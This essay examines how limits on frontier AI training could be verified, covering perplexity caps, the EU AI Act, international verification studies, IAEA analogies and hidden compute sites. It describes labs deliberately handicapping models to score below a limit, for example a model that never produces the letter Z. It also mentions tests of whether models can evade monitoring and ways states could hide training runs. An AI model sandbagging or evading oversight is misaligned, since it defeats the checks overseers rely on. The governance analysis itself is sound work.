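Comparisons are difficult partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 225. The first divides the passage into 250 tokens, so its average loss per token is 0.9. The second uses longer tokens and needs only 200, so its average is 1.125 and it seems worse. Dividing by the number of characters would give 0.225 for both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change in tokenization from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. If it doesn't, the graph may be missing some real progress between those models.

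Outsiders can measure the perplexity of open-weight models. Ivanov compared such models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* and estimated that ability still rose 52% as fast among models with the same perplexity as it did at the open-weight frontier. Ivanov calls it far from certain that the leading closed models behave similarly, but if they do, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

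A zero-knowledge proof of the model's loss, or a test inside a TEE, could fill in some of the table. Researchers have so far demonstrated such proofs only on models much smaller than GPT-4.5 probably is, but the TEE test could handle larger models.

Neither method deals with a lab that wants its model to look worse than it is. Proof that a score is genuine is reassuring when a lab is advertising its model, because the lab wants a good score. But a lab that has promised to stay below a limit wants a bad score, and the same proof would certify the score of a model that the lab had deliberately handicapped. Larsen and Lifland of the AI Futures Project, writing with Westover, give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any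 text containing that letter, because it gives such text a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. They therefore want competent auditors to read the training programs and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, which requires much more access than checking a score.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December with its own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's openness and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, and that using it as a limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. According to Faisal, Kaplan made the first point using OpenAI's own models and Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

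| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. It also mentions another of Anthropic's concerns, that labs could use a pause in pretraining to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues share this concern, because a lab that broke the agreement or outlasted it could then catch up very quickly. They still want labs to adopt the limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a temporary delay provides more time and labs could improve the standard later.

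Faisal reports that Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: an overall score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the labs would check the results. These measures are probably more relevant to the danger than perplexity, but they are harder to verify. An auditor can recalculate perplexity from the weights and a text. But an estimate of how much faster Anthropic's researchers work with AI would depend on the company's internal records and on a judgement of how fast they would have worked without it.

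### What the law lets regulators inspect

The European Union's AI Act already gives officials access that rival labs lack. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. Developers must also document how much computing power they used and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also restrict or withdraw a model from the European market and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

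With such access, the Commission could test a model on a secret text of its own and learn more than the public can from OpenAI's graph. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as well as systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A capability limit would matter most for models that labs have not yet released. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's figures included three unreleased models, and that the one from November scored well above the best model the company had on sale.

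American law relies more on what developers report. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* describes rules in the EU, the United States and China as relying on audits and self-reporting. The board says that self-reporting cannot replace external oversight.

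Thresholds based on computing power may also miss important models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Even with perfect verification, a treaty that set its limit at 10²⁶ operations could allow some of the most capable models.

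No lab or government appears to have adopted technical verification of limits on AI training or capabilities. Apple and Meta let users' devices check attestation reports, but only to protect privacy, and NVIDIA's location tool serves export controls. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is giving evaluators standing access to its safety practices, so at least for now it has chosen human review over technical proofs. The evaluators may well find problems that no cryptographic proof would reveal, but other labs and governments have to trust both the evaluators and Anthropic's decisions about what the evaluators see.

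### What studies of international agreements found

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025 by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examined which agreements between states would be verifiable. They deliberately made the problem hard, so that their conclusions would survive changes in technology and politics:

- Developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so checking only the biggest sites is not enough.
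- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing power can do.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

Their first finding was that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Some would need only existing hardware, while others would require large investments. They thought that, with serious effort, governments could verify rules on AI development and use in data centres within a few years. In one scheme, simple, single-purpose devices would monitor data centres, and a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, would check the records without exposing secrets. MIRI's low-trust proposal, which uses network taps and a sealed-off computer room, is a more detailed version of much the same idea.

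The second finding was that some activities, above all the detailed behaviour of AI in mobile devices such as weapons, would remain very difficult to verify for technical and political reasons. The third was that near-term research and government policy could improve the prospects for later agreements by making verification cheaper and less of a security threat.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
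|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

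By this assessment, the November understanding between Trump and Xi covers the subject least likely to be verifiable. An inspector could perhaps confirm that a missile's control room has a seat and a button for a human operator, but not that the operator would ever overrule the machine.

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI's technical governance team published *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* in November 2024. MIRI's *Summary* of it, updated in 2026, covers three goals. The first, tracking chips, could begin almost immediately with inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. The second is to show that nobody is using those chips for large-scale training. Verifiers could examine logs, rerun some of the work on hardware that both sides trust, or limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, because large training runs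 need fast connections. They could also classify work by its power use and network traffic, but MIRI warns that these indirect signs are hard to rely on against someone trying to deceive, especially as algorithms improve and training spreads across more sites.

The third goal is to let countries evaluate one another's models. A TEE could confirm that the tested model is the one the developer trained or deployed, but MIRI thinks existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. It also says that AI abilities are outpacing evaluators' capacity to test them, so two governments might agree on which model they tested and still not know what it can do.

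The UN board's brief takes a similar position and explains why so many proposals focus on computing power. Frontier AI needs a lot of it, and chips are physical and countable, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need the cooperation of relatively few firms. One option the board considers technically feasible is for developers to notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Cloud companies would check that the developer had done so before renting out the chips. But some of the largest labs use their own data centres, so they would be checking themselves.

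These three documents agree on a good deal, but they aren't independent. Scher is also an author of the Oxford study, and took part in the expert discussion behind the UN brief along with Harack, Trager and Brundage. MIRI believes that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth, which gives it a strong reason to want an agreement to be possible. The optimism about data centres in all three documents is therefore better read as the considered opinion of a small field than as three separate confirmations.

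### Lessons from nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience in checking that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), a paper for a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, examines which of 24 IAEA verification tools have a possible counterpart for AI, and discusses three in detail. It leaves aside whether to found an "IAEA for AI", an idea people often dismiss because nuclear technology and AI differ so much.

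| IAEA tool | Counterpart for AI | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| A database of news, research papers, trade announcements and other public material, which analysts check by hand | A public database on AI models and hardware | High |
| Voluntary reports from states beyond what treaties require | Voluntary reports from labs on computing power, incidents and audits | Medium |
| A complete list of the nuclear material at a site | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

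The ratings mostly reflect how much permission each tool needs. Researchers could build a public database without anyone's permission, but it would contain only information that was already public. The hardware list would be far better evidence, but Krawec rates it low mainly because no international body has the power to demand it.

The arithmetic behind the IAEA's lists would suit chips well. Inspectors compare what they find with what the records say should be there:

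expected stock = last count + deliveries − removals

If a data centre had 5,000 GPUs at the last count, received 400 and removed 150, it should have 5,250. An inspector who finds 5,210 can ask about the missing 40. Chips are easier to count than nuclear powders and solutions, which inspectors have to weigh and analyse. Inspectors could also compare independent kinds of evidence, as the IAEA does. A declaration of 5,250 GPUs should be consistent with the manufacturer's sales records, the electricity bill and satellite photographs of the cooling equipment.

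The comparison with uranium fails when inspectors need to determine how a chip was used. Weapons-grade uranium is physically different from reactor fuel, and enriching it can leave traces that inspectors detect years later, but a GPU that has trained a forbidden model is physically the same as one that has done only permitted work. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can also copy them without limit, which is impossible with uranium.

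Nuclear limits also go out of date more slowly than limits on computing. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, and has used that figure for decades. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁶ at the start. An AI treaty would need a procedure for lowering its limits, and each reduction would bring more data centres, including smaller ones, under inspection.

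### Whose chips and whose secrets

An American verifier and a Chinese prover would first have to agree on the equipment that does the checking. A rival state has good reason to distrust an American chip maker's attestation keys, and whoever holds the machine may be able to extract them. The UN board says that both sides would have to audit the hardware and software together to build confidence that neither contained a secret backdoor. It also suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard jointly, which would take the machine out of the prover's sole possession.

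Inspection can also reveal too much. The UN board warns that even a data centre's location or computing capacity could expose strategic information. An inspector who counts the chips at a military site learns roughly how much AI the army can run, and power monitoring might show when a new model is nearly ready. Harack and colleagues regard this conflict between transparency and security as the central political difficulty for some agreements. They suggest keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors counting GPUs don't also see a missile laboratory.

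Some researchers in the US and China are willing to work on these problems together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., November 2026), written by a group that includes Chinese and Western scholars, draws on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could verify. It argues that verification could widen the scope for cooperation on risks that cross borders. The paper doesn't commit either government.

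### Undeclared sites

Monitoring equipment is useless in a building that the verifier doesn't know about. The size of the building needed for a secret training run follows from a simple calculation:

GPUs needed = total operations / (operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds)

If each GPU can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, training with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 GPUs. At 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site would draw about 45 megawatts, enough for a large town. Satellite imagery or intelligence work would have a fair chance of revealing it.

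A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only about 3,200 GPUs and 4.5 megawatts of power, so it could fit in an ordinary industrial building. A cluster of 8,000 such GPUs, roughly the number of chips that an Indian pharmaceutical company reportedly sent on to Russia, could finish it in 36 days. If decentralised training becomes as efficient as Harack and colleagues assume, a state could also divide the larger run among ten small sites. These smaller runs are more worrying in light of McCandlish's remark about Claude, which suggests that a modest amount of computing power may already be enough for a leading model.

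MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than buildings, since few factories can make advanced chips and every chip has to pass through the supply chain. This would work best for chips made after an agreement. To account for the millions of chips already sold, states would have to search old sales records, and a government that had bought some secretly would be unlikely to disclose them. Whistleblowers could help, and MIRI suggests arranging interviews with insiders in advance, but an engineer in an authoritarian state would take an enormous risk by talking to foreign inspectors.

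### What inspectors can replace

On-site inspectors would reduce the need for several technical methods. They could count chips and read serial numbers instead of relying on signed replies to a landmark server. They could seal the servers and watch them with cameras, which would make it harder to open a machine and extract its keys. They could follow the cables to confirm that two groups of chips have no fast connection, and return without warning to see whether anyone had added one. MIRI compares such visits to inspections under the START treaties on nuclear weapons, and thinks the visits would need a closer and more detailed agreement than remote methods.

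An inspector who stands beside a running GPU can't tell what it is computing, so the verifier still needs trustworthy logs, recomputation or attestation. Physical inspection also requires the host's permission. A country that refuses inspectors at one building may have a secret AI project there, or a legal military one that it doesn't want a rival to see.

### The sceptics' case

Experts disagree about whether hardware-based verification between states can work. The UN board cites estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Optimists can point out that most of the components exist in some form, but pessimists can reply that nobody has yet operated a complete system against a state trying to defeat it, and that attacks have repeatedly succeeded against trusted hardware that customers thought was safe.

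The timeline also supports the sceptics' case. Harack and colleagues answered "yes" for data centres on the assumption of five years of serious effort, starting in 2025. A year later, more than a thousand people at the leading labs were still asking a government to help begin that effort. If AI research is as close to automation as they believe, the equipment may arrive after it would have been most useful.

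In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow and is preparing to go public. Any limit that kept the labs in their current positions would benefit the leading company. Verification can show whether labs comply with a limit, but not whether they set it at the right level or in whose interest they chose it.

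Harack and colleagues reply that governments choose which agreements to pursue partly based on what they can verify. Two states that would each slow down if the other did will keep racing if neither can tell whether the other has slowed. Harack and colleagues give the example of new inspection methods that helped make possible the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles.

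Verification doesn't have to catch every violation to be useful. Suppose a state would gain G by cheating and lose L if the other side found out, and that the chance of discovery is p. Cheating pays on average only if

(1 − p) × G > p × L

With a 30% chance of discovery, the threatened loss L has to be at least 2.3 times the gain G to deter a state that reasons this way. For a company, L might include fines, lawsuits and the loss of its European market. For a great power, L may be little more than the end of the agreement, while G could be a lasting lead in AI. Discovery also has to come early enough to matter. The 8,000-GPU cluster finishes its training run in 36 days, so inspectors who visit every six months could arrive after the training is over and the weights are already in another country.
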